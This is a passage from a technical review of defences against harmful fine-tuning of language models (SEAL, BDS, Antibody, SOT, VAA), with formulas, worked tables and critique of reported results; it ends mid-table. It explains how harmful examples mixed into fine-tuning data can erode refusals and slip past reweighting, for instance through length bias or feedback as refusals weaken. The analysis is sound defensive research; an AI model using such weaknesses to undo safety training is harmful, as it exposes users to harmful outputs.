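BDS is based directly on a general method for choosing training data from *A Bayesian Approach to Data Point Selection* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2024). That method uses nearly the same two updates, but with a small set of examples from the target task instead of refusals. Xu and colleagues leave the denominator out of their update from the start and summarise the resulting rule as "loss alignment", meaning that once the model does well on the trusted examples, training examples that also have a low loss gain weight. In BDS the trusted examples are refusals,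 so a benign example's loss has to fall mainly because the model learns the user's task during the run.

### Why the weights need softmax

The scheduler needs a function that turns $\omega_i$ into a weight. Hu and colleagues compare three, and the choice makes a large difference.

The identity function uses $\omega_i$ as the weight, so the gradient step changes each weight in proportion to $-\ell_i(\theta)$. Because losses are positive, every weight falls and can become negative. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-\omega_i})$, keeps weights between zero and one, but its step is proportional to $-\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)\,\ell_i(\theta)$, so every weight still falls. Softmax, as in SEAL, raises the weights of examples whose loss is below the weighted mean.

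The table shows the difference for the four examples from the previous section, which have losses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 3.0. It lists their weights after one full-batch step, with a step size of 0.1 for the identity function and 2 for the others.

| Loss | Identity (from 0.25) | Sigmoid (from 0.50) | Softmax (from 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
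| 3.0 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

All three functions put the examples in the same order, but the total weight keeps shrinking under identity and sigmoid. Xu and colleagues had the same problem in their first experiments, where most of the weights drifted to zero. They solved it with a prior that favours weights whose sum is close to a fraction $\beta$ of the number of examples. The user has to choose $\beta$, much as a SEAL user has to choose how many examples to keep. Softmax fixes the total at one without such a choice.

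On SST2 with a harmful ratio of 0.10, Hu and colleagues obtained these results:

| Weight function | HS (%) | FA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.2 | 93.7 |
| Sigmoid | 16.7 | 92.2 |
| Identity | 16.5 | 0.0 |

They attribute the two poor results to the falling weights, which have the same effect as discarding the data. This fits the FA of zero under identity, since Llama2-7B also scores 0% on SST2 without fine-tuning. Negative weights, which would train the model away from the user's examples, could also have contributed. The explanation doesn't fit the sigmoid result. A model with an FA of 92.2 has clearly learned from the user dataset, and if the weights had vanished, training on the refusals alone should have produced a low HS. The difference in the scale of the weights may explain more. With 1,000 examples, softmax weights average 0.001, whereas sigmoid weights start at about 0.52, so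 harmful examples may have had hundreds of times more influence early in the sigmoid run than under softmax.

Softmax weights sum to one even if every fine-tuning example is harmful, so softmax can then only move influence from one harmful example to another. For that case, Hu and colleagues used 5,000 safe examples instead of 1,000 to make the defence more stable.

A relative rule helps only if harmful examples have higher losses than benign ones. Hu and colleagues argue that they do because benign data agree better with the safe set. A simpler reason also applies on SST2, where the benign responses are short labels that a model soon learns to predict and the harmful ones are free text. The short labels can't be the whole explanation, because BDS also reached an HS of 2.3 on AlpacaEval, where the benign responses are free text too.

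Timing also matters, because a benign example from an unfamiliar task has a high loss until the model has learned the task. Hu and colleagues analyse this for the identity function by comparing the learned weights with those the scheduler would have learned if it also had clean data from the user's task. In their theorem, a discrepancy at step $t$ of a $T$-step run contributes to the final discrepancy in proportion to $T - t$, so early discrepancies have the most effect. They don't extend the theorem to softmax.

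### How much each loss counts

The safe loss and the user loss pull the model in different directions, so their relative scale matters as much as the weights within the user dataset. The printed update for the model follows, on average, the gradient of

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell_m^{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

The first sum gives each of its $M$ terms a weight of one. The second is a weighted mean, because the softmax weights sum to one. If the average loss is 1 in both sets and each has 1,000 examples, the safe set contributes 1,000 and the user dataset contributes 1, so the entire user dataset has as much influence as a single refusal.

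The experiments probably did not use this scale. A figure in the paper tracks the weights during training, and according to its caption, the softmax weights "are scaled by" the size of the safe set for clarity. Multiplying by that size, 1,000, brings the average weight to one, so a typical user example would count as much as a typical safe one. But the caption describes the plotted values, and neither the equations nor the pseudocode includes the factor.

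BDS raised FA on SST2 from 0% to 93.7%, which would be surprising if the user's data had a thousandth of the total influence. Such a gain is still possible, because the gradients of the safe loss shrink once the model has learned the refusals, and the optimiser, a version of Adam, then enlarges the gradients that remain.

An experiment with different priors suggests that the scheduler's own update did use the small weights. HS was 1.2 with a flat prior on $\omega$, and between 20.1 and 21.8 with five Gaussian priors whose standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 10. Hu and colleagues suggest that a Gaussian prior may impose incorrect constraints when the harmful ratio is unknown, but this doesn't explain why the prior with a standard deviation of 10 did about as badly as the one with 0.1.

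The printed scale explains this. Take a harmful example whose loss is 2 above the weighted mean. The data push its $\omega_j$ down with a gradient of $2\sigma_j$, or about 0.002 at the start, while a prior with a standard deviation of 10 pulls it back with a gradient equal to one hundredth of the distance moved. The two balance after a move of about 0.17, which lowers the example's weight by only 16%. A narrower prior allows even less movement, so all five priors keep the weights nearly equal. If the weights in this update were 1,000 times larger, the two gradients would balance after a move of about 3.9, and the example would lose 98% of its weight.

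Both clues could be right if the program rescales the weights in the model's loss but not in the scheduler's. Checking the training code would settle this. The answer also affects how to interpret an ablation in which Hu and colleagues removed the weights and HS rose. If each unweighted example counted fully, removing the weights may have increased the user dataset's total influence as well as spreading it evenly across examples.

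Xu and colleagues tune the balance between the two losses. They found that counting every example once, as the Bayesian derivation requires, didn't reflect their preference for the trusted set, so they multiplied each loss by an "impact constant". When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model, they set the constant to 1 for trusted examples and 0.5 for the rest.

### What the Bayesian framing adds

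The Bayesian framing lets researchers derive the objective and include prior knowledge, such as a rough idea of how much of the data is useful. Hu and colleagues say it also makes the defence adaptive, because the posterior depends on the user's dataset. SEAL's weights also depend on the user's dataset, but SEAL does not use a Bayesian argument.

Drawing many samples from a posterior could also measure uncertainty by showing whether an example's low weight is well established or could easily have been higher. BDS uses only the last state of a single run, so it does not provide this measure.

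BDS may also not sample from a posterior at all. With softmax and a flat prior, no proper posterior exists. The weighted mean loss always lies between the lowest and highest loss in the dataset, so the likelihood stays above a fixed positive value however far $\omega$ moves, and its integral over all $\omega$ is infinite. The convergence theorem that Hu and colleagues cite assumes that the gradient pulls the parameters back more and more strongly as they move away from the origin, which isn't true for $\omega$.

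The noise is probably also too weak for proper sampling. Xu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1, for which the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of 1, but they used 0.00001. Hu and colleagues write the noise at full strength in their paper, but their settings make it implausible that they ran it that way. A standard run has 2,000 steps with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so learning could shift it by about 0.02 in total. If the learning rate is $\eta$, full-strength noise would shift it by about 0.14 and overwhelm most of what the model had learned. So in practice BDS is probably close to ordinary gradient descent on the two losses.

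In one robustness test, Hu and colleagues started all the $\omega_i$ at the same value and varied that value from 0.001 to 10. Softmax depends only on the differences between parameters, so every run began with identical weights and followed the same update rule. The small spread in HS, from 1.1 to 1.5, therefore shows how much results vary between equivalent runs, although Hu and colleagues present it as evidence that BDS is insensitive to the starting value.

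### A network that predicts the weights

One number per example is of no use for a new dataset, so Hu and colleagues offer a second version, the neural scheduler. A language model with 125 million parameters processes each example, and the scheduler averages its internal representations over all tokens. A linear layer turns the average into $\omega_i$. The loss on the user dataset trains this network through the same update as before, with the network's parameters $\phi$ in place of $\omega$. Without the prior, the noise and the constant factors, it is

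$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha\,\ell_j(\theta)\,\nabla_\phi\,\sigma_j\big(\omega(\phi)\big)$$

Hu and colleagues present a weight network as more scalable than a separate weight for each example, because the number of parameters no longer grows with the dataset. For 1,000 examples, though, it replaces 1,000 numbers with 125 million. The more practical advantage is that similar texts get similar weights. Xu and colleagues, who use a small weight network on top of the main model's representations, expect this to smooth the weights. A harmful example with a low loss can then still be given a lower weight because it resembles others with high losses.

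To test transfer, Hu and colleagues trained the neural scheduler on one SST2 dataset and used it, without further training, to assign weights to two new datasets. One came from SST2 and the other from AGNEWS, a news classification task. They then fine-tuned the language model with those weights.

| Scheduler | Trained on | Applied to | HS (%) | FA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number per example | SST2 | the same data | 1.2 | 93.7 |
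| Neural | SST2 | the same data | 1.7 | 93.7 |
| Neural | SST2 | unseen SST2 data | 2.5 | 93.2 |
| Neural | SST2 | AGNEWS | 2.8 | 89.2 |
| One number per example | AGNEWS | the same data | 1.1 | 89.1 |

Transferring the weights worsens both scores only slightly. Plain SFT on AGNEWS had an HS of 30.7, so the transferred weights appear to provide most of the protection that weights learned on AGNEWS itself would. Hu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that examples have a transferable "safety attribute".

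However, this test is easy. SST2 and AGNEWS are both classification tasks with short labels as responses, and the harmful examples in the standard setup come from BeaverTails for every task. The scheduler could do well on AGNEWS by recognising the style of BeaverTails or by giving long answers a low weight. Transfer from SST2 to AlpacaEval would be a better test, because the scheduler would have to distinguish harmful free text from harmless free text.

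## What other signals can set the weights?

SEAL and BDS treat a high loss as a sign that an example is harmful, but an unfamiliar task or an unusual answer can also cause a high loss. Antibody uses more specific evidence, basing its weights on how likely a safety-trained model is to refuse each request compared with answering it. Safety Optimal Transport measures how close the user's examples are to known harmful ones. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment reweights the refusals from which the model learns its safe behaviour, rather than the user's examples.

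### The probability of a refusal

Antibody computes a score for every example in the current batch. Nguyen and colleagues define it as the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the user's response $y_i$ and that of a generic refusal $y_r$, such as "I cannot fulfill your request". A softmax over the batch turns the scores into weights:

$$r_i = \log\frac{P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{P_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in \text{batch}} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

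The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the scores affect the weights. The model takes one training step on the weighted loss, and the algorithm computes new scores for the next batch. Antibody has no selector to train and doesn't use the safe set at this stage, because the model has already been trained on it.

A log-probability is a loss with the sign reversed, so the score equals the loss on the refusal minus the loss on the response. Antibody computes both losses with the same model, whereas SEAL's loss gap compares the loss on a single response under two models. Comparing the response with a refusal also helps to separate a hard benign example from a harmful one. Suppose the responses in two such examples both have a loss of 3.0. For the benign request, a refusal is also improbable and might have a loss of 3.0, which gives a score of 0. For the harmful request, the refusal might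 have a loss of 0.1, which gives a score of −2.9.

The table applies the formulas to an invented batch of four examples, using average losses per token.

| Example | Loss on response | Loss on refusal | Score | Weight ($\tau = 1$) | Weight ($\tau = 5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short maths solution | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Long maths solution | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Answer from an unfamiliar task | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
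| Harmful answer | 3.0 | 0.1 | −2.9 | 0.002 | 0.11 |

Nguyen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which gives the harmful answer less than a hundredth of the weight it would have under plain SFT. A higher temperature makes the weights more even, so the harmful answer gets more weight.

Nguyen and colleagues plotted the scores of their training examples and found that harmful ones generally scored lower than benign ones even before fine-tuning. The gap widened during training, as the benign responses became more probable. They saw the same pattern with the 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' attack, which come from a different source than the harmful data in Antibody's safety training.

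### Long answers and short ones

The table uses averages per token, but the printed formula does not. $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole response, so its logarithm adds up the losses of all the tokens. Nguyen and colleagues assume for simplicity that the responses in a batch have similar lengths. When they don't, the weights can change completely. Here is the same batch with summed losses and a refusal of ten tokens:

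| Example | Tokens | Loss on response | Loss on refusal | Score | Weight ($\tau = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short maths solution | 50 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Long maths solution | 150 | 75 | 30 | −45 | 0.00 |
| Answer from an unfamiliar task | 100 | 150 | 30 | −120 | 0.00 |
| Harmful answer | 12 | 36 | 1 | −35 | 0.00 |

The short solution gets practically all the weight, and the one-sentence harmful answer ranks above the long solution. If the short solution were not in the batch, the harmful answer would get more than 99.99% of the weight.

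If all responses had the same length, this bias would disappear, but the weight would still concentrate on a few examples. With 100 tokens in every response, summing the token losses instead of averaging them would multiply the differences between responses by 100, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.01. A batch of 16 examples would then often behave like a batch of one. Refusal length also affects the scores, because Nguyen and colleagues pair each user example at random with one of 100 generic refusals. With the losses in the table, a refusal of 20 tokens instead of 10 would raise a benign example's score by 30.

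The bias would help the defence on classification tasks, where the benign responses are short labels, but not on AlpacaEval. Antibody also did worst on AlpacaEval, with an HS of 24.2 compared with at most 1.5 on three other tasks. But the AlpacaEval run used 100 passes through the data instead of 20, which could equally explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues have published their code, which would show whether the program divides by length.

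### When refusals weaken

Antibody's weights depend on the model being fine-tuned on the user's data. If harmful examples make refusals less probable and harmful answers more probable, both changes raise the harmful examples' scores, so those examples gain weight and do more damage in the next step. The harmful answer in the first table starts with 0.2% of the weight. If its loss falls from 3.0 to 2.0 while the loss on the refusal rises from 0.1 to 1.0, its share grows to 1.3%. If its loss then falls to 1.0 and the loss on the refusal rises to 2.0, its share grows to 8.6%.

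The same feedback can help the defence, because as the model learns to solve the maths problems, their scores rise and the harmful answer loses weight. The result therefore depends a good deal on the start of training, when the benign scores are still low. BDS has a similar feedback loop, but it keeps training on refusals, which tends to raise the loss on harmful answers again. Antibody has no such correction during fine-tuning, so its safety training has to prepare the model in advance.

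Nguyen and colleagues add two terms to the safety-training loss for this purpose. Both use a set of harmful requests with compliant answers. Write $L_{\text{harm}}$ for the loss on this set and $L_{\text{align}}$ for the loss on the refusals. The flatness term is

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi - \theta\| \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi),$$

the most that a parameter change of length $\rho$ could reduce the loss on harmful answers. The algorithm approximates the minimum with a single step of length $\rho$ against the gradient of $L_{\text{harm}}$. For a small $\rho$ the term is therefore about $\rho\,\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}\|$, and minimising it shrinks the gradients of harmful examples. Such examples then have little influence at the start of fine-tuning, whatever their weights.

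A model that gave harmful answers with near certainty would also have small gradients on them. The loss on refusals rules this out, because the model can't make both a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt highly probable. The goal is a plateau where harmful answers are unlikely and small parameter changes don't make them much more likely.

At each step the algorithm adds the gradient of $L_{\text{sharp}}$ to that of $L_{\text{align}}$, multiplied by

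$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\ \xi - \frac{\nabla L_{\text{sharp}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{align}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\|^2}\right\}, \qquad \xi = 5.$$

$\lambda_t$ is zero if training on refusals already flattens the harmful loss fast enough, and greater than 5 if the two gradients conflict. Nguyen and colleagues note that with a constant $\lambda$ the update becomes that of Booster, so this part of Antibody refines the earlier method. They measured the gradients at the start of fine-tuning and found that harmful examples had smaller gradients than benign ones, and smaller gradients than after plain SFT on refusals.

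The flat region may be small, since the term only encourages flatness within a radius $\rho$ of 0.1. SEAL's LoRA setup has about 7 million trainable parameters. With that many parameters, an Adam step at Antibody's learning rate of $10^{-5}$ has a length of roughly 0.03. Four such steps in the same direction would go beyond the radius, and a standard run has about 1,250 steps. Most steps follow the benign examples, and the flat region could extend further than the training requires. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that small harmful gradients can accumulate, which is why they add the weights.

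The other term targets the feedback directly. The algorithm simulates a harmful update and trains the model to give generic refusals $y_r$ even after it:

$$\theta_{\text{pert}} = \theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\|}, \qquad L_{\text{refusal}} = -\sum_{x} \log P_{\theta_{\text{pert}}}(y_r \mid x)$$

The sum runs over the harmful requests. This keeps the denominator of the score high for harmful examples, so their weights stay low if the model begins to drift. It may also help by teaching the model the stock refusals that appear in the score. A model trained only on refusals written for particular requests could refuse reliably and still assign a low probability to a stock refusal, which would raise the scores of harmful examples.

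The complete safety-training loss is $L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_t L_{\text{sharp}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{refusal}}$. It requires a harmful answer to each of about 5,000 requests, but the provider needs these answers only once per model, not for each user.

### Distances to safe and harmful references

Antibody's weights depend on how likely the model is to refuse a request, so a harmful example keeps its weight if the model doesn't recognise the request as harmful. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) introduces Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), which uses outside examples of harm instead. SOT compares the user dataset with a safe reference set and a harmful one. In the experiments, the safe set consists of 50 trusted examples from the user's own task, and the harmful set consists of 5,000 examples from BeaverTails.

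Optimal transport measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Imagine each user example as a pile of sand whose size is the example's weight, and each reference example as a hole. The holes all have the same size, and together they hold exactly as much sand as the piles contain. Moving one unit of sand from pile $i$ to hole $j$ costs $C_{ij}$. A transport plan $T$ lists how much sand moves from each pile to each hole, and the optimal transport distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that empties every pile and fills every hole:

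$$\mathrm{OT}(P(w), Q) = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} C_{ij}, \quad \text{where } \sum_j T_{ij} = w_i \text{ and } \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_Q}$$

$P(w)$ is the weighted user dataset and $Q$ is a reference set of $N_Q$ examples. SOT obtains the costs by running each request and response through the safety-trained model and taking its internal representation of the last token. The cost is the cosine distance between two representations, which is zero if they point in the same direction. The best weights bring the user dataset close to the safe reference and keep it far from the harmful one:

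$$\min_w\ (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OT}(P(w), Q_{\text{safe}}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(P(w), Q_{\text{harm}}), \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

A small example shows what each term does. Take four user examples, two safe references $S_1$ and $S_2$, and one harmful reference $H$, with these costs:

| User example | To $S_1$ | To $S_2$ | To $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
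| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With equal weights, the lowest-cost plan sends A and B to $S_1$ and C and D to $S_2$, at a cost of 0.1. No other weights can lower this cost, so the safe reference gives no reason to prefer C to D. The harmful reference gives one, because D is much closer to it than C is. The best weights are 0.25 each for A and B, 0.5 for C and zero for D.

C receives D's weight because the plan must fill the hole at $S_2$, and C is the only other example nearby. If A received it instead, half of the sand for $S_2$ would have to come from A or B at a cost of 0.5. A rule based only on the distance to the nearest reference would treat A, B and C alike. SOT's weights also depend on whether the weighted dataset covers the whole safe reference, which should help preserve the variety of the user's task.

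### The Safety Optimal Transport algorithm

Like SEAL, SOT uses softmax weights that start out equal. It then works as follows.

1. Compute the representations of all user and reference examples. The model stays frozen throughout, so this happens only once.
2. Draw 200 user examples and find the cheapest plan to each reference set. An extra term rewards plans that spread the sand widely, which makes the problem fast to solve with an iterative method called the Sinkhorn algorithm.
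3. Change the weights by gradient descent on the objective.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 250 rounds.
5. Keep the 80% of user examples with the largest weights and discard the rest.
6. Fine-tune the model on the remaining examples with the weights $w'_i = e^{w_i} / \sum_j e^{w_j}$.

SOT avoids Antibody's feedback problem because its weights are final before fine-tuning starts. But step 6 removes most of the differences learned in the earlier steps. The weights $w_i$ sum to one over 5,000 examples, so they average 0.0002. Even an example with ten times the average weight has $e^{0.002} \approx 1.002$, so the final weights are practically equal.

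The program may use a different scale. A plot in the paper shows weights that average about one, with means of 0.77 for harmful examples and 1.01 for safe ones. On that scale, an average harmful example would count 79% as much as an average safe one in step 6. If SOT discarded nothing, these weights would only lower harmful examples' share of the training signal from 10% to about 8%. On either scale, most of the protection has to come from discarding the bottom 20%, as it does in SEAL.

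### What the harmful reference adds

Some examples in the paper show why the safe reference isn't enough. One user example pairs a request to put a list of pornographic search terms into lower case with a response that does so. With the safe reference alone, this example got a high weight, probably because it resembles an ordinary formatting task. Adding the harmful reference lowered the weight.

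The harmful reference alone is too crude. With only that reference, SOT gave low weights to two harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in topic: a description of a television programme about crime and disasters, and a refusal to reveal a singer's home address. With both references, it gave them high weights again. SOT also gave a low weight to a harmless exercise in capitalising a sentence about noise in a yard. The paper reports this as a success on the grounds that the example is low-quality, but a user who wanted the model to learn capitalisation would disagree.

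These cases reflect the method's main assumption that distance between representations tracks harm and not just topic or format. This assumption can be sensitive to the choice of safe reference. Replacing the 50 task examples with general safe examples from BeaverTails made the fine-tuned model more harmful than plain SFT did. This is probably because safe answers to sensitive questions resemble harmful examples more than ordinary instructions do, so the safe reference moved the weights in the wrong direction. A provider therefore needs someone to check a few dozen examples from every new task.

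The harmful reference is easier to reuse, and a different harmful dataset worked about as well. But the reference needs to be broad. The paper acknowledges that the weights may be wrong for kinds of harm that the reference doesn't cover. A provider with thousands of known harmful examples could also train an ordinary classifier on them, so SOT's extra complexity is justified only if it has advantages over this simpler use of the same data.

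### Safe examples that the model forgets easily

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, apply weights to the refusals in safety training, before any user data arrive. Their method, VAA, rests on the observation that harmful fine-tuning doesn't weaken all refusals equally. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model and repeatedly tested its answers to the requests from its own safety training. Let $HS_i^t$ be 1 if the answer to request $i$ is harmful at test $t$ and 0 if it is safe, with $t = 0$ before fine-tuning. The forgetting count is

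$$\mathrm{ForgotNum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big(HS_i^t > HS_i^0\big),$$

the number of tests at which a refusal that worked before fine-tuning has failed. Chen and colleagues call a safe example vulnerable if its count is at least one.

When they fine-tuned on SST2 data with harmful ratios of 0.10 and 0.20, the model forgot about twice as many safe examples as it did without harmful data. They emphasise that the forgotten examples overlap heavily between the three runs, but they measure the overlap relative to the smallest set. That set comes from the run without harmful data and is about half the size of the other two, so at most about half of the examples forgotten in each of the other runs can be common to all three.

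The overlap between tasks matters more for the method. Chen and colleagues also compared SST2, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and AGNEWS at a harmful ratio of 0.10, and again found substantial overlap. A provider can therefore estimate in advance which refusals a future user's data will weaken. VAA does this with a trial run on Alpaca with 10% harmful data, and divides the safe set into vulnerable and invulnerable groups.

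This division wrongly assigns to the invulnerable group some examples that the model has failed to learn. If the model already gives a harmful answer before the trial run, $HS_i^0$ is 1 and the count can never rise above zero.

The provider then repeats the safety training with a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst instead of the average loss. For each group $g$, VAA combines the ordinary loss with the loss after a small change to the model's parameters:

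$$f_g(\theta) = (1-\mu)\,\ell_g(\theta) + \mu\,\ell_g(\theta + \epsilon_g), \qquad \epsilon_g = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \ell_g(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_g(\theta)\|}$$

The change $\epsilon_g$ has length $\alpha$ and points in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest. It represents the parameter shift that later fine-tuning will cause. Chen and colleagues found that the loss on vulnerable examples is more sensitive to such shifts. The factor $\mu$ grows from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns to refuse and then to keep refusing when its parameters change.

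At each step, VAA draws training examples from one of the groups, choosing group $g$ with probability $q_g$. It raises the probability of groups with a high loss:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta f_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta f_h(\theta)}}$$

Suppose both groups start at 0.5, the vulnerable group has a loss of 1.2 and the other a loss of 0.4. With $\eta = 0.5$, the probability of the vulnerable group rises to 0.60 after one update and to 0.69 after another if the losses stay the same. (VAA observes only the loss of the group it has drawn, so it divides that loss by the group's probability to make the updates correct on average.)

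VAA raises an example's weight when its loss is high, whereas SEAL lowers it. The examples VAA reweights are trusted refusals, so a high loss means only that the model hasn't learned an example well enough.

Much of the reweighting comes from the grouping itself. If 1,000 examples are vulnerable and 4,000 are not, choosing between the groups with equal probability gives each vulnerable example four times the weight of each other example. VAA starts from equal probabilities, so this weighting applies from the first step.

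Chen and colleagues report that VAA lowered harmful scores more than the defences they compared it with across four fine-tuning tasks, while preserving performance on the user's task. They tested the grouping, sampling and parameter changes together. Like Booster, VAA acts only during safety training, so harmful examples in the user's dataset keep their full weight. A provider could combine it with a method that weights the user's examples.

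The table compares the signals, including those of SEAL and BDS.

| Method | Signal | Required data besides the user dataset | When weighting happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Loss under a model also trained on the safe set | Safe set | Before fine-tuning, for each user dataset |
| BDS | Loss under the model during fine-tuning | Safe set | During fine-tuning |
| Antibody | Probability of the response relative to a generic refusal | Refusals and harmful answers for safety training, plus generic refusals | During fine-tuning, anew for each batch |
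| SOT | Distance to safe and harmful references | A few dozen trusted examples of the user's task and thousands of harmful ones | Before fine-tuning, for each user dataset |
| VAA | Whether a trial run makes the model forget a refusal | Safe set, and a trial dataset with harmful examples | During safety training, once per model |

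## Do refusals survive, and how much of that is due to the weights?

In their designers' own tests, the methods that weight the user's data all produced safer models than plain SFT. With BDS and Antibody, HS usually stayed between 1 and 2, about what plain SFT gives when the user dataset contains no harmful examples. So refusals do survive in these tests, but it is harder to say how much of that is due to the weights, because each method also changes something else. SEAL and SOT discard a fifth of the data, BDS trains on refusals throughout fine-tuning, and Antibody starts from a model with special safety training.

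### What SEAL's win rates measure

SEAL's main user dataset combines 90,000 ordinary examples from SlimOrca with 22,000 red-teaming conversations, which are meant to provoke harmful answers. In their main tables, Shen and colleagues report win rates instead of harmful scores. GPT-4 compares two answers to the same prompt, one from the model under test and one from a model trained with plain SFT on the whole dataset, and picks the better one. A win rate of 50 means the two models did equally well.

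Two of the test sets concern safety. HEx-PHI contains the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote for their attack experiments. Anthropic HH, from the AI company Anthropic, contains dialogues that test whether a model is both helpful and harmless. Shen and colleagues compared SEAL with three simpler methods:

- Random selection keeps a random 80% of the user dataset.
- Data Selection via Importance Resampling (DSIR) also keeps 80%, but favours examples whose wording resembles that of the safe set.
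- SafeInstr keeps everything and adds safety examples equal to 2–3% of the dataset.

| Method | HEx-PHI, Llama-3-8B | HH, Llama-3-8B | HEx-PHI, Merlinite-7B | HH, Merlinite-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 56.3 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| DSIR | 54.0 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 62.3 |
| SafeInstr | 64.5 | 58.0 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| SEAL | 69.3 | 60.2 | 61.5 | 76.7 |
| SEAL with SafeInstr | 77.3 | 67.2 | 64.9 | 76.4 |

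HEx-PHI has 330 instructions. If GPT-4 judged one pair of answers for each, a win rate in this range has a standard error of about 2.6 points. SEAL's 13-point lead over random selection on Llama-3-8B is therefore unlikely to be luck, but its 5-point lead over SafeInstr could be. On Merlinite-7B, SafeInstr slightly outperformed SEAL on the same test, although it needs no selector and removes no training data.

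When combined with safety examples, selection added 13 points on HEx-PHI for Llama-3-8B but only 2 for Merlinite-7B. This suggests that the two methods largely overlapped for Merlinite-7B, while selection did something for Llama-3-8B that extra safety examples didn't.

Win rates don't measure how often a model refuses, because GPT-4 may pick the more polite of two refusals or the vaguer of two harmful answers. A model with a win rate of 69.3 could therefore refuse almost always or comply often. The comparison with the original safety-trained model is more informative. When Shen and colleagues kept between 20% and 80% of the data for Merlinite-7B, its average win rate on the two safety tests stayed close to the original model's.

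Even that average is an imperfect measure of safety, because HH also measures helpfulness. At 80%, SEAL improved Merlinite-7B over plain SFT by 26.7 points on HH and 11.5 on HEx-PHI, so most of the measured safety gain came from the test that mixes safety with helpfulness.

### Other explanations for SEAL's gains

SEAL's safe set also comes from SlimOrca, so a selector that recognised only that collection's style would rank the 90,000 ordinary examples above the 22,000 red-teaming ones. If it kept the top 80%, or 89,600 examples, it would discard nearly all of the red-teaming data without having learned anything about safety.

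The DSIR results provide a partial check, since DSIR selects examples by their similarity to the same safe set. On Llama-3-8B, it did slightly worse than random selection on HEx-PHI, so matching the wording was not enough to produce SEAL's gain. But DSIR compares only the frequencies of words and short phrases. A language model's losses also reflect an answer's format, tone and structure, so SEAL could still have distinguished examples by source using features that DSIR doesn't measure.

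Adding good refusals to the user dataset, written in the style of the red-teaming conversations, could separate the explanations. A selector would keep these refusals if it had learned safety, but discard them if it had learned the source. Counting how many red-teaming examples each method removed would also show whether DSIR failed to remove them or removed them without making the model safer.

Shen and colleagues also tested SEAL with a safe set and a user dataset from different collections. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 49,900 benign examples from OpenOrca, with a cleaned version of Alpaca as the safe set, and kept 90% of the data. SEAL's win rate was slightly below that of random selection on HEx-PHI (52.6 against 53.5) and slightly above it on HH (52.0 against 50.2). Its advantage had mostly disappeared, as we would expect if the selector depended on a difference in source. But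 the user dataset also contained nothing harmful to remove, so this experiment can't show whether the selector depends on such a difference.

The amount of training is a more serious problem. The table below gives Merlinite-7B's gain over plain SFT, in win-rate points averaged over HEx-PHI and HH. Shen and colleagues trained the selector with one of two smaller models.

| Selection method | Keeping 20% | Keeping 80% |
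|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.2 | 5.0 |
| SEAL, selector trained with Pythia-2.8B | 14.5 | 15.7 |
| SEAL, selector trained with Phi-3-mini | 14.2 | 19.1 |

Random selection keeps the harmful ratio the same. Keeping 20% of the data at random leaves about 4,400 red-teaming examples among 22,400 and cuts training from 16 hours to 3. This protected Merlinite-7B as well as SEAL did with a subset of the same size, probably because the model had fewer harmful examples to learn from and received fewer updates.

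At 80%, SEAL gained three to four times as much as random selection, so its ranking was clearly informative. But any defence that discards data or slows learning can look protective simply because the model learns less. A fair comparison therefore needs a plain SFT run with the same amount of training, and on this dataset such a run accounts for all of SEAL's gain at 20%. None of these experiments tests the weights, since SEAL gives equal weight to every example it keeps.

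### BDS with and without weights

BDS does use its weights in training, and the results Hu and colleagues report for it are the strongest of any of these methods. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples, some harmful and the rest from SST2, together with 1,000 refusals. The table compares the HS they report for BDS and three other methods.

| Harmful ratio $p$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Mean |
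|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 | 33.6 |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 39.1 | 21.9 |
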